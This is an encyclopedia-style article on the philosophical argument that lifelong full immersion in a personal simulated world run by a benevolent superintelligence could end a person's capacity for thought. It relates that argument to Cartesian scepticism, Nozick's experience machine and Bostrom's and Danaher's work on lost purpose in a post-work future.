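# Cognitive euthanasia: whether total comfort in a simulated world could end human thought

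## The imagined future and the claim about it

Cognitive euthanasia is the painless ending of a person's capacity for thought by a well-meaning machine that keeps their body or brain running. The phrase comes from *A country of geniuses in a data centre*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of AI. The essay is about a future that some people hope for, in which an AI far more capable than any human gives each person a simulated world built to their taste. It argues that if certain philosophical accounts of thought are right, people who lived entirely inside such worlds would eventually have no thoughts or experiences at all, so they would not be happy, bored, lonely or fooled.

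The author places the essay somewhere between a blog post and an article manuscript, and wrote it mostly to think through a discomfort with some utopian visions of AI. Most of it summarises existing philosophy. The new part comes late and connects that philosophy to an imagined future. The title puns on a phrase from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He has described powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning very clever machines. The author uses "genius" in the older sense of a spirit, like the evil genius or demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything, and asks what would happen if the spirit were kind.

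### The conversation behind the essay

The picture of the future comes from a blog post by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. *A country of geniuses in a data centre* quotes a passage in which she recalls suggesting to someone from Anthropic that human contact might become scarcer in a world of limitless material abundance, because people would no longer need it to meet their other needs. "Most interactions will be simulated in the Singularity," he answered. She pressed him, and understood him to mean that each person would have a private version of the Matrix, the simulated world where machines keep humanity in the 1999 film. She asked whether a simulated copy of somebody might be untrue to the original if it did whatever the user liked. She does not remember his exact reply, but writes that the gist was that the original person had no rights over what the likeness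 did, and that the likeness would want to do what the user wanted.

This anecdote comes from one opponent of the industry, who tells it partly from memory and does not name the man it describes. It is not evidence of what Anthropic plans or favours. The essay calls the man an engineer and treats the vision as extreme, but also as where a common set of hopes naturally leads.

The engineer's reply uses the term "the Singularity", which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made popular. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) sums up Vinge's idea as a technologically led intelligence explosion, in which machines become able to improve their own design, the improved machines do this even better, and human abilities soon fall far behind. The result would be a superintelligence, an AI that outdoes people at practically every intellectual task. The argument about cognitive euthanasia assumes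 that the explosion happens and goes well, so that the superintelligence can run simulated worlds and sincerely wants the people in them to flourish.

Others have defended parts of the engineer's picture more carefully. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky imagines people who exist as software, perhaps as simulations of particular human brains. Programmers would send such a person the same light and sound signals as a real place, and the person would experience whatever world they wanted, or whatever world the controller of the environment wanted. Karnofsky thinks this could be very good or very bad. It could free people from hunger, disease and pain, but it could also give whoever runs the computer almost unlimited power over them. He assumes that these people would be conscious, an assumption that the essay on cognitive euthanasia questions for anyone whose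 life is enclosed enough. Imagining the Digital Future's *A celebration society will emerge as abundance becomes civilization's natural state* offers a nearer-term hope. It forecasts that fully immersive virtual reality will arrive in the 2030s and that by 2040 people will live in several "geographies", some of them virtual.

### A house by the sea

In an invented case, a superintelligence asks a woman how she would like to live and then simulates a house by the sea for her. Her body lies in a clinic, where machines feed and exercise it, while signals to her nerves let her feel the stairs, smell the salt and hear the gulls. Her brother, or a likeness of him, is there with two old friends and a neighbour, and they all give way to her. If she says the neighbour's boat is green, the neighbour agrees, although it was blue the evening before, and when she next looks at it, it is green. It rains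 when she wants rain, and when she wants a quarrel she gets one, with the outcome she prefers.

The house, the bay and the company make up a personal simulated world, a computer-generated environment made for one person and adjusted to that person's wishes. The woman is its occupant. Her life need not be comfortable, since she can ask for a storm that takes the roof off and a hard winter of repairs. But she lacks friction, which here means constraint on her thinking by something other than herself, such as a boat that stays blue whatever she says about it or a brother who goes on disagreeing with her.

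She lives in full immersion, which the essay calls "full enmeshment", if she lives only in the simulated world and has no dealings outside it. In partial immersion, she might spend her weekends at the house and the rest of the week at a job in town, among people nobody designed for her. The argument applies only to full immersion, so it excludes much of what enthusiasts describe. Karnofsky expects digital people to deal with the real world and do most human jobs, and he pictures communities of them sharing one environment. People who live in several "geographies" would presumably come and go as well.

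A fully immersed occupant is still causally connected to the outside world. Her body takes in food from it, and a machine there sends her every signal she receives. She counts as fully immersed because she has no dealings with that world, meaning she never perceives the clinic or addresses the machine. In the essay's version of his story, Descartes is in the same position, because he does not know that the demon exists and never converses with her. If the occupant could call the superintelligence, knowing what it was, and argue about the terms of her stay, she would have one relationship outside the house, and the case would no longer be a clean example of full immersion.

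The last term, mental content, means what a thought, perception or wish is about and how it represents that thing as being. If the occupant thinks the boat is green and a friend thinks it is grey, their thoughts are about the same boat but have different contents. Wishes and fears have content too, because to want rain is to want something in particular to happen. A being with no mental content would therefore want nothing and fear nothing, and nothing would seem to it to be the case.

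That consequence is awkward for a world designed around wishes. According to the essay's argument, the occupant ends up with no wish to live by the sea and no belief, true or false, about where she lives, although most people would say she is enjoying herself and mistakenly believes she lives by the sea. The superintelligence still detects brain patterns that used to accompany wanting rain, and still supplies the rain, but the patterns are no longer wishes.

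### Why "euthanasia", and why an expensive kind

The author uses the phrase "cognitive euthanasia" once in the essay, almost in passing, and does not define it. Euthanasia ordinarily means deliberately and painlessly ending a life for the sake of the person who dies, usually someone who is gravely ill and has asked for it. The occupant's case is similar in that the motive is kind and she feels no pain. Once the loss was complete, she could not notice it, because noticing is itself a thought with content.

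In other respects the word "euthanasia" fits loosely. The occupant's body stays alive, her brain still behaves like a thinking person's, and in the simulated kitchen she keeps making remarks about the boat. Nor does anyone intend the end of her thought. A doctor who performs euthanasia means to end a life, whereas the superintelligence means to provide a good one and might sincerely report that it had succeeded, which makes the case closer to a fatal mistake in a well-run hospital.

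Consent is unclear too. The woman agreed to a house by the sea. She can hardly have agreed to stop thinking if neither she nor the machine expected it, and afterwards there would be nobody to ask. (Elmore has a separate objection, that people today do not want such a future in the first place.)

The essay adds, in brackets, that this euthanasia would be "very resource-intensive". Unlike an ordinary death, it would require computers to keep simulating surf, bees and an agreeable brother for as long as the occupant's body or brain lasted, which could be a very long time with a superintelligence's medicine. If the argument is right, no mind would be there to perceive the simulation, except possibly those of the simulated companions or the superintelligence itself, because the accounts of thought the essay draws on allow for machines with minds.

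The essay gives no figures for what all this would cost, but some considerations suggest the cost would be modest. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), who ask in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* what sort of simulation humanity might already inhabit, group simulations centred on one person with the simpler and less expensive kinds. This is plausibly because the computer need only work out what that person perceives. It need not generate the back of a neighbour's house, for example, until the person walks round it. In the forecast published by Imagining the Digital Future, immersive virtual reality even reduces human demand for matter and energy, since people could have on demand the experiences for which they once needed possessions.

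But these comparisons are with other ways of giving a person the same experience, so they don't matter if the person has no experience. The waste would also grow with the population. Karnofsky thinks the number of digital people could become enormous, on computers spread through the galaxy and beyond, and the essay observes that admirers of simulated paradises often count on great numbers of new beings to live in them. If all these beings were fully immersed from the start, each would add to the demand for energy without, on the essay's reasoning, having any experience.

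### Contact as part of thinking, and contact as exercise

The essay's claim is easily confused with a more familiar causal claim, that a lack of effort or contact weakens thinking over time. For example, a driver who follows a satellite navigator's instructions for ten years may find that she can no longer cross her own city without it. This kind of loss is gradual, psychologists can measure it, and practice may reverse it.

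The essay makes a constitutive claim, that contact with the world is part of what thinking is, so without contact there is no thought. Debt depends on creditors in the same way. A man is in debt only if he owes somebody money. If every creditor vanished, along with everyone who could inherit the right to be paid, his debts would end at once rather than dwindle through neglect, even though his account book stayed the same. On the constitutive claim, the occupant's brain is like the account book, and can stay in perfect order after the thing it used to record has gone.

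Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose that the superintelligence, to prevent slackness, has the occupant learn Greek and play chess every morning at the limit of her ability. That might completely resolve the causal worry, but it would not address the constitutive one if the Greek teacher and the chess opponent were part of the same indulgent world. Or suppose that the constitutive claim is false. The occupant would still have thoughts about her boat, but comfort might make them duller every year.

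The two claims also need different support. Experiments on skill and effort bear on the causal claim, but they can hardly settle the constitutive one, because a scan of the occupant's brain and a transcript of her conversation could look the same whether or not she was thinking. Only an argument about what thinking is could settle that, which is why the essay discusses Descartes much more than computers.

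The essay says that people would lack thoughts "in the long run" because they may still remember real things, though the phrase sounds like gradual decay. A woman who spent forty years among real boats before she moved into the house may keep something of that contact in memory, and the author is unsure how long it could sustain her thinking.

### A conditional conclusion

*A country of geniuses in a data centre* argues that if a certain family of views about scepticism and mental content is true, then full immersion would eventually leave people without minds. These views centre on a reply to Descartes, which holds that a being wholly cut off from the world would have no thoughts and so could not even be deceived. They draw support from two living philosophers, John McDowell and Robert Brandom. The author is "somewhat friendly" to the views and open to the conclusion that cognitive euthanasia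 would happen, but does not try to prove either.

One can reason from the conditional in two ways. Someone who holds the views should accept the conclusion about the house by the sea (modus ponens). Someone who finds it obvious that the occupant would go on enjoying her view of the bay can instead conclude that the views are false (modus tollens). The author allows for this second reading and grants that it would teach humanity less about how to conduct itself. It would still matter to philosophers, who would have to give up a well-known answer to scepticism because of what it implies about a comfortable woman in a clinic. Which reading to choose depends on whether one is more confident in the theory or in the verdict on the case. The author leans towards the theory but doesn't estimate how likely it is to be true, or therefore how likely the outcome is.

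## How losing thought differs from losing purpose or living in an illusion

The essay objects to the house by the sea because the woman there could stop thinking. Most people who dislike the idea would give other reasons. They might say that she has nothing worth doing there, that her life is a lie, or that she never properly agreed to it. Philosophers have written a good deal about the first two complaints, but they usually assume that she goes on thinking.

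### Purpose when machines do everything better

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. They then live in what he calls a "solved world", where no practical goal requires human effort and people can redesign human nature. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental" and asks what would then give life a point.

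Bostrom separates two degrees of the problem, as Chace explains in a review of *Deep Utopia*. In shallow redundancy, machines do every paid job better and more cheaply, but people can still live well by making things, having fun and doing unpaid work they enjoy. In deep redundancy, the pastimes lose their point too. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book gives two of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could keep a body fit while its owner slept, and an AI could edit a new skill straight into a brain, which would leave no practical reason to exercise or study. Bostrom even applies the idea to parenting. The Independent quotes his suggestion that parents might slightly harm a child whenever they indulged in "some DIY parenting", because a machine would have done it better.

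People in such a world could presumably adjust their brains so that none of this bothered them. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. According to Chace, he illustrates the doubt with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City* who has rewired himself to take great joy in carving perfect chair legs. Peer still feels this joy after carving hundreds of thousands of them, so he isn't bored even though his life is boring.

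Bostrom's remedy for shallow redundancy is a leisure culture, which would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation the way schools now prepare them for jobs. For deep redundancy, he offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence". One is artificial purpose, a goal someone takes up although nothing requires it, such as climbing Everest. Another is "sociocultural entanglement", as when someone makes a present by hand because the feeling it expresses depends on who made it. Arena Magazine mentions a related idea, the "gift of purpose", which someone receives when a friend needs them, and no one else, to do something. The blog Bayesian Investor (2024) reports that much of the book is about social interaction as an adequate source of purpose.

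Hammerton puts more weight on two other replies. One is that lives in the solved world could be so full of pleasure and beauty that a shortage of meaning would matter less. The other is that there might be no such shortage. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value, which redundant people cannot do. Bostrom asks why being virtuous, and loving and appreciating the good things that already exist, should not be enough. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but unfinished, because Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning and does not systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals.

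In *Automation and Utopia*, John Danaher (2019) says that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that society should hasten its end. Agatonović (2025), writing about Bostrom's book, is more concerned about losing work, since it has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. Danaher worries instead about automation spreading to the rest of life. He fears that it will block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, manipulate and dominate them, and turn them into "moral patients", who passively receive well-being and no longer bring about change.

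People could escape this by merging with machines and so remaining useful. Danaher considers this at length but prefers retreating into virtual worlds. The Dublin Review of Books quotes his claim that history "bends towards the utopia of games". Pitts's review of *Automation and Utopia* describes simulations fitted to each user, where people exercise skill and virtue and interact meaningfully, although the outcome matters little. So Danaher recommends something like a simulated world as a cure for lost purpose, while *A country of geniuses in a data centre* treats one as a threat to thought.

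### What a life project is made of

Everyone in these books has a mind. Peer could not exult in a chair leg unless he took it to be one, and a moral patient in Danaher's sense still has well-being. Danaher's term "obsolescence" is also milder than it sounds. He told the interviewer Luke Robert Mason, in *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, that he did not mean people would become extinct or irrelevant, only that their activities would be "less significant".

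The essay objects that this whole discussion starts at too high a level. Suppose the woman in the house by the sea decides to write a history of the bay. Her project consists of many small attitudes. She wants the book to be accurate, believes that the harbour wall is older than the chapel, sees a date cut into a stone and wonders whether a later mason recut it. Without any such beliefs, wishes or perceptions, she would have no project, not even a futile one. But people can have these attitudes without a project. A man who has lost every ambition can still see that it is raining and wish it would stop.

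Losing thought is more basic than losing purpose in the sense that purpose depends on thought, but that doesn't make it more likely. Bostrom's problem, the loss of purpose, arises once machines are good enough at everything, however minds work. Cognitive euthanasia also requires a disputed theory of mental content to be true. Someone who gives that theory a one-in-ten chance could reasonably spend more time on Bostrom's problem, though if the theory is true, that problem doesn't arise for anyone who has lost the capacity for thought.

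The essay uses the example of a frog to distinguish two meanings of "purpose". On McDowell's account of perception, a frog represents flies and snapping turtles because it has to cope with its pond, where it must catch the flies and avoid the turtles. One could call this coping the purpose of the frog's life. But a man in a mid-life crisis would probably not be consoled to hear that his life has a purpose because he is "competently inhabiting" his "environment", and he would be even less consoled to learn that a frog's life has a purpose in the same sense.

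The man already has what the frog has and wants something more. The woman in full immersion may have that something more, or at least its outward signs, since she has a book to finish and a village that admires her for it. The essay's doubt is whether she has what the frog has. If flies flew into a frog's mouth wherever it aimed its tongue, and turtles vanished when it flinched, it would have nothing left to cope with, and giving it an ambition would not change that.

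### Whether games and challenges would restore contact

If purpose and contact with the world are different things, restoring one doesn't necessarily restore the other. In Bostrom's solved world, climbing the real Everest is useless, since a machine could carry the climber to the top. But she is still in contact with ice and wind, which don't change to suit her. Someone who climbs a simulated Everest, where the slopes become gentler whenever she tires, may feel just as much purpose while meeting no resistance.

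Her simulated mountain could be stricter than that. Suppose the superintelligence gives the woman a chess opponent who plays to win. She can resign or ask for a weaker opponent, but while the game lasts her bishop moves only along diagonals. She does not control that constraint, so the game supplies some friction. It does so only because the superintelligence has declined to indulge her, which departs from the future Elmore's engineer described. An artificial purpose can therefore make a personal simulated world less indulgent, if the designer allows it.

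It is less clear whether a strict chess program also reduces the isolation. The opponent and the board are part of the simulation, and the essay argues that anyone who accepts the reply to Descartes cannot count them as contact with a world, because they would then also have to count the room that the demon made Descartes hallucinate. Someone who thinks simulated objects are real enough will disagree and regard the program as a cure. The value of games as a remedy therefore depends on a dispute about simulated worlds that has nothing to do with purpose.

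Remedies that involve other people work better, provided that the people are real. A friend who needs the woman's help with a broken fence can reject her first attempt and tell her why. A simulated friend that asks for help because she enjoys being asked makes her feel just as useful, but it doesn't judge the fence independently. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom calls relationships one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. He suggests that something would be lost if a robot replaced a parent, even if nobody ever noticed, because people value their connection to a particular person. The essay's argument also implies that a perfectly obliging replacement would give the other person no independent judgement to respond to.

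Danaher's virtual worlds pose less risk to thought than their name suggests. Pitts reports that human players would operate some of the characters, and that Danaher expects a meaningful connection with the real world to continue. If a person in another town operates the woman's neighbour, the neighbour can keep insisting that the boat was blue. She would then be dealing with someone outside her simulation, perhaps without knowing it, and it would be doubtful whether she was fully immersed.

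The remaining remedies do nothing for contact. Pleasure, heartrending beauty and enhanced powers of appreciation can only help a person who is able to take something in. Bostrom's suggestion that meaning might come from loving the good has the same limit, because a person must be able to think of something before she can love it. A dull chore would do more for contact, even if it gave her no purpose that Metz would recognise. If the woman left the clinic once a week to scrub a floor that a robot could scrub better, she would be back among things that nobody had arranged to suit her.

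### The experience machine

The best-known version of the complaint that her life is a lie is Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (1974), an extract from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick asks the reader to imagine that neuropsychologists can stimulate people's brains so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while they are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. Customers choose their experiences from a large library. Every two years they leave the tank for ten minutes or ten hours to choose experiences for the next two years, and while inside they believe that everything is really happening. Others can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

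He expects most readers to refuse, and gives three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to the question of what someone long in the tank is like. Lastly, the machine confines its users to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagines further machines to fill the gaps, such as one that turns people into whoever they would like to be, and one that produces in the world whatever results they would have produced. He finds these unsatisfying too, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

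Nozick used the experience machine to challenge the view that nothing matters in a life except how it feels from the inside. If that view were true, a machine offering better feelings would be an obvious choice. The philosopher Roger Crisp, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), sums up Nozick's view as "you have to be in contact with reality". On this view, people value writing a novel or being kind, not merely believing that they have done so. Kraut (2024) describes the machine's users as passive consumers of experience, and takes Nozick to mean that people would not choose the machine and should not.

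In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick returned to the idea with an example that needs no technology. A man is happy because he believes that critics admire his art and his family loves him. In fact, the critics snicker behind his back, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Nozick observes that few parents would wish such a life on a child, however pleasant it felt. The man wants the admiration and love to be real, and takes pleasure in them because he thinks they are.

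The deceived artist in this example still has beliefs, and the trouble is that they are false. The person in the tank will also "think and feel" that they are writing a novel, and believe it is really happening. Nozick has to assume that such beliefs persist, because he wants to hold the inner life fixed and ask whether anything else matters. The essay on cognitive euthanasia denies that the inner life would stay fixed, because in the long run even the false belief about the novel would disappear.

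Nozick's description of plugging in as "a kind of suicide" is about character, though it sounds much like cognitive euthanasia. He argues that nothing makes it true that the person in the tank is brave, kind or witty, but he never suggests that the person has stopped having experiences. In 1989 he added that someone on the machine would seemingly make no choices, which goes a little further because it removes one kind of mental act. He also distinguished his question about value from the questions of whether you can know that you are not already plugged in and whether the machine's experiences might themselves make up a real world. None of these questions is about whether someone who stays plugged in would go on having experiences.

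The two arguments also give different people a reason to refuse. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, has no reason to object to Nozick's machine if it works as described. But if the essay's argument is right and pleasure requires thoughts or perceptions that are about something, the hedonist should refuse full immersion as firmly as anyone, because the pleasure would eventually stop. People who value truth would have a weaker objection than they think, because a person in the tank would have no false beliefs either.

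The details of the machine affect which argument applies. Nozick's 1974 customers come out every two years, recognise that they have been in a tank and make a decision about it. Their immersion is therefore partial, though only just, and the essay's argument does not apply to them. His 1989 version drops the regular breaks and asks about spending the rest of one's life in the machine with no memory of having entered, which is much closer to the case of the woman in the clinic. He also allows temporary use there, because the machine might teach people something or give them acceptable pleasures in limited doses. Both arguments would therefore allow visits and raise concerns about permanent residence, though Nozick's objection is that a permanent resident's life would be unconnected to anything actual.

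Nozick considers a machine that gives everybody the same illusion, with each person's experiences fitted to everyone else's. He finds this less objectionable than being alone in an illusion, but still objectionable, because people want reality as well as shared experience. Brandom's theory, however, ties thought to the exchange of reasons with others, so a shared illusion might provide what thought needs and a solitary one lacks. Real people who contradicted one another inside a common simulation could keep one another thinking, even if every object they argued about was simulated.

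### What people say when asked

Nozick did not survey people about his experience machine, and later philosophers suspected that people refuse it for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. One possible reason is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever situation one is already in. Nozick's readers start in the real world, so this bias alone might explain a refusal.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by asking people to imagine learning that their lives so far had been simulated, and to choose between staying connected and returning to reality. When told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, 87 per cent chose to stay connected. When their real lives were described as less grim, people split roughly in half.

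Dan Weijers (2014) gave undergraduates questionnaires about Nozick's experience machine, with about 80 students answering each version. Only 16 per cent would enter the machine as Nozick originally described it. Weijers then wrote versions in which a person had already spent time in and out of the machine, with the most pleasant experiences inside it and the least pleasant outside. In some, the students judged what would be best for somebody else. Across these new versions, about 30 to 55 per cent favoured the machine.

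The samples are small, and with 80 respondents a result near one half could easily be off by ten percentage points. But the rise from 16 per cent to as much as 55 is too large to be chance. It suggests that people refuse the original machine in large part because they prefer what is familiar, and perhaps because they fear strange equipment. It does not show that people are indifferent to reality. In the prison version, reality is so unpleasant that even someone who values it highly might stay away. In the milder versions, about half of De Brigard's respondents would have given up the only life they knew to return to the real one. Some of those who stayed may have reasoned that if a machine had chosen their present lives to be pleasant, their real lives must be dreadful.

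The questionnaires also leave out details relevant to the choice. De Brigard's scenario does not specify whether the other people in the simulated life have minds, or whether the machine gives its user false beliefs even about the simulation. A respondent who imagines sharing the world with real friends is making a very different choice from one who imagines being the only mind in it.

None of the figures measures how people feel about cognitive euthanasia, because respondents to every version of the question were told they would have experiences, and none were told that thought might cease. The 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine are willing to give up truth for pleasure, but they might well refuse if they expected the pleasure to end along with their thoughts.

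De Brigard's scenario also bears on the essay's argument because it asks people to picture someone who has always lived in a machine, then learns the truth, understands it and makes a choice. The theories behind the essay imply that if the life was enclosed enough, no such person could have existed. Respondents apparently had no trouble with the story, but this is a weak reason to reject the theories. People also follow stories about time travellers who prevent their own births, even though those stories contain a contradiction.

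### Approval given after the change

The remaining complaint is about consent. Elmore compares enthusiasts for the Singularity to the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that forcibly absorbs other people and rewires them to serve it. The Borg needn't worry about its victims' terror, she writes, because "once the Borg rewrites them, they will want to be Borg." She recalls friends who used to say that anyone intelligent enough would see that the Singularity would solve all the problems people thought they had with it. She says this belief excused them from taking criticism seriously or worrying about the consent of everyone else on Earth.

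*A country of geniuses in a data centre* is more sympathetic to the enthusiasts here. It suggests that the people who will live in a future may be the right judges of it, and it finds no compelling argument that an ordinary person would end up disliking a personal paradise. Much of bringing up children consists of putting them into situations that they dread and later appreciate. The essay leaves the matter open and admits uncertainty about the ethics.

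The comparison with children supports less than it might seem to. A woman whose parents made her learn the violin may be grateful at thirty, and her gratitude is some evidence that the lessons were good for her, because she could have come to resent them, as plenty of adults do. The Borg's converts could not have come to resent their conversion, because the process that changed them also made them approve of it. If a procedure would make people approve of it whatever else it did to them, their approval is no evidence that it was good for them. The personal simulated world lies somewhere between the two. It need not alter its user's brain directly, but it surrounds her with companions who agree with her, including that she was right to come.

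A wish can deserve respect even if a change in the person helped to form it. Tyrrell (2021) discusses a scene from *Star Trek: Voyager* in which Captain Janeway has separated a woman called Seven from the Borg and overrules her wishes. Janeway tells Seven that she lost the capacity for rational choice when the Borg assimilated her, and that Janeway will choose for her until it returns. Tyrrell finds this arrogant, and sees in it the attitude of doctors who try to make disabled people normal whether they agree or not. All adults have wishes they did not choose to acquire, so dismissing Seven's on that ground alone would mean dismissing nearly everyone's.

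Elmore and her opponents may disagree about how much a changed person's approval of their life should count. If the essay's main argument is right, they need not settle this for full immersion, because approving of a life requires thinking about it, and the occupants would no longer be thinking. Even if a superintelligence surveyed a million of them and recorded perfect satisfaction, the results would not show whether anyone was satisfied.

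Since she arrived with forty years of memories, the woman may go on thinking for a long while, and her approval in the fifth year would be real. It would give the superintelligence some evidence about the first five years but little about the five-hundredth, just as a patient who feels well on the first day of a treatment can't vouch for its effects in old age. She couldn't settle the matter by coming out regularly to report, because the breaks would make her immersion partial, and her reports would describe a different arrangement.

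This does not mean full immersion would always be wrong. People who think euthanasia is permissible usually rely on a request the patient made beforehand, knowing what it meant, since the patient cannot approve of it afterwards. By the same standard, enthusiasts for full immersion would need people's consent before they went in, and could not rely on their contentment once inside. That consent would have to cover the possibility that they might stop thinking, which the woman's consent did not. People who began their lives inside a simulation could not give such consent.

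## The argument from scepticism about the external world

The essay's argument about full immersion begins with a thought experiment from René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes sets out to discard every opinion he has any reason to doubt and rebuild the sciences on what is left. His senses sometimes mislead him about small or distant things, but he finds it hard to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown with a piece of paper in his hands. Then he remembers that he has often dreamt just this while lying undressed in bed.

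Descartes thinks that even if he is dreaming, something must be real, because dreams are like paintings. A painter who invents a satyr combines parts of real animals, and even in the strangest picture the colours are real. To extend his doubt, he supposes that a malignant demon of enormous power and cunning spends all its effort deceiving him. The sky, the earth, colours and sounds would then be illusions, and he would falsely believe that he has hands and eyes. Descartes does not think such a demon exists. He imagines it because his old beliefs keep returning and he wants a supposition strong enough to help him resist them.

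The demon produces doubt in two steps. First, its victim believes that he is sitting by a fire when there is no fire. Nearly everything he believes about his surroundings is false, so he knows nothing about them. The second step extends the doubt to anyone who hears the story. A student reading by a lamp can point to its warmth and to his memory of switching it on, but the victim could cite the same sort of evidence. The student therefore cannot show that he is not the victim, and it becomes hard to see how he knows that there is a lamp. His belief may well be true, but that is not enough for knowledge, since a lucky guess can also be true.

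Many replies are objections to the second step, for instance that the student can know about the lamp without first ruling out every way of being wrong. The reply that matters for cognitive euthanasia is an objection to the first step, namely that the victim does not believe anything.

### Cartesian and Kantian doubt

The philosopher James Conant distinguishes two kinds of doubt in "Two Varieties of Scepticism" (2012). Cartesian doubt is about whether things are as they seem, such as whether there really is a lamp on the desk when there seems to be one. Kantian doubt, named after Immanuel Kant, is about how anything can seem to be any way at all, such as how something in a person's mind can be about a lamp, so that it could be right or wrong about one.

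A Cartesian doubter who reads a letter wonders whether the news in it is true, while a Kantian doubter wonders how ink marks can carry news, true or false. Similarly, when a friend groans, the Cartesian wonders whether he is really in pain or pretending, and the Kantian wonders how the noises and movements of a body can even look like pain.

The Kantian question comes first, because a thought has to be about a lamp before it can be mistaken about one. It is also more threatening than Cartesian doubt, which may force a doubter to give up his claims to knowledge but leaves him his mind and all his opinions. If the Kantian question had no answer, he would have no opinions, and no doubts either, since a doubt must be about something.

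Descartes comes close to the Kantian question when he says that dreams borrow their materials from real things. In the demon story he removes the real things but keeps the illusions, and he does not explain where their materials now come from. He could answer with his suggestion in the third meditation that some ideas are innate, meaning that the mind has them from its own nature. Anyone who accepts that enough ideas are innate can hold that the demon's victim keeps his thoughts.

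### The transcendental response

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* describes a type of argument that philosophers trace to Kant. Such arguments start from something the sceptic accepts, such as that we have experiences, and claim that it would be impossible without something the sceptic doubts. This requires a stronger necessity than causal necessity. Light of certain wavelengths is causally necessary for seeing, for example, but someone who doubts the whole external world also doubts the physics of light.

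Kant's best-known example starts from the fact that people are aware of their mental states as ordered in time, such as a pain after a pleasure. He argues that this requires awareness of something that lasts throughout. The sensations do not last, and nobody observes a permanent self when looking inward. He concludes that the lasting thing must be an object outside the mind, so the sceptic's inner life already depends on awareness of the outer world. Conant and Kern (2014), introducing a collection of papers on scepticism, report that the contributors who write about knowledge of the external world agree that Kant aimed to undermine the fundamental premise of the doubt. These contributors draw different lessons from his attempt.

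The transcendental response to the demon works in a similar way. To be mistaken is to represent something as other than it is. If the victim wrongly believes that there is a fire in the room, some state of his must be about fire. But in the essay's version, the demon made him moments ago in an otherwise empty void. He has never been near a fire or met anyone who talked about one, and nothing he does will ever bring him into contact with one. According to the response, a correct account of mental content implies that such a being's states are not about fire or anything else, so he has no beliefs and therefore no false ones. He is, according to the essay, no more ignorant of the world than a star or a water droplet.

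The original story therefore contradicts itself, like a story about a widower who never married. Just as removing the word "widower" would still leave a man, removing the victim's beliefs would still leave a brain whose neurons fire as a deceived man's would. This is what defenders of the response mean by the victim's position.

Without the first step, the second is unsupported. The student feared having a full set of beliefs about the world that were nearly all wrong, but according to the response, total isolation could not produce this condition. He might still wonder whether he has a mind at all, but the demon story gives him no reason to, and he could not wonder about this without a mind.

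The response reassures the student less than this may suggest. Suppose the demon seized a man last night after he had lived forty years among real lamps. This evening he would presumably still have thoughts about lamps, and they would be false. The student cannot use the response to rule out being that man, because it covers only victims who have always been cut off, or have been for so long that earlier contact no longer counts. For the same reason, a woman who enters the clinic at forty is a harder case for the essay than a person who begins life there.

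### From the demon's victim to the house by the sea

Unlike Descartes' malicious demon, the superintelligence that runs the house by the sea is kind, but the response doesn't depend on the demon's motives. The victim lacks thoughts because he is isolated, and well-meant isolation would have the same effect. Descartes himself mentions a pleasant illusion at the end of the first meditation, where he compares himself to a captive who dreams of liberty, begins to suspect that he is dreaming, and plays along because he dreads waking up.

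The essay sets out its reasoning in prose. As numbered premises it looks like this:

1. A being in the position of the demon's victim has no mental content.
2. A fully immersed occupant is related to her surroundings as the victim is to his, in every respect that matters to mental content.
3. Having a mind consists in having states with mental content.

Therefore a fully immersed occupant has no mind.

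Premises 1 and 2 imply that the occupant has no mental content. With premise 3, it follows that she has no mind. The argument is valid, so any fault must lie in a premise.

Premise 2 needs its qualification, because the woman in the clinic differs from the victim in obvious ways. She has companions of a sort, and a house that responds to what she does. She also has a past. The premise holds only if none of these differences gives her thoughts something to be about. (For a woman with real memories, that could be true only after a long time.)

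The first two premises are in tension. Descartes never says when the demon's deception began, and the essay makes the victim's isolation more extreme by having the demon create him moments earlier in a void. This makes it easier to accept that he has no thoughts, but it also makes him less like the woman. A victim deceived for fifty years in rich and consistent surroundings would resemble her closely, but it would be much harder to believe that he has no thoughts. The argument needs a single description of the victim that makes both premises true.

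Premise 1 depends on a theory of mental content, and the essay offers two. It first discusses McDowell's, which ties thought to perceiving and acting, and then Brandom's, which ties thought to answering to other people. Premise 2 comes into question later, when the essay discusses whether a simulated world is a real environment for its occupant. Hilary Putnam's brains in vats are also relevant there. The comparison of former outsiders, people born inside and part-time visitors tests the premise again. Premise 3 would fail if some experience were not about anything, a possibility discussed under experience without thought about the world.

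### Descartes' certainty that he is thinking

Descartes's own second meditation suggests an objection to premise 1. He looks for something the demon cannot make him wrong about, and finds that if the demon is deceiving him, he must exist. He is equally sure that he is thinking. Perhaps he doesn't really see light or feel heat, but he seems to, and he says that this cannot be false. So the victim could apparently prove that he has at least one thought, although he supposedly has none.

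But the proof works only for someone who thinks it. A parrot can learn to say "I am thinking", but saying it does not make it true. If the woman in the clinic says the same words, defenders of premise 1 will reply that the brain activity behind them is no longer a thought, so Descartes' reasoning has no thought to start from. Insisting that she is thinking those words assumes that premise 1 is false, which is the point in dispute.

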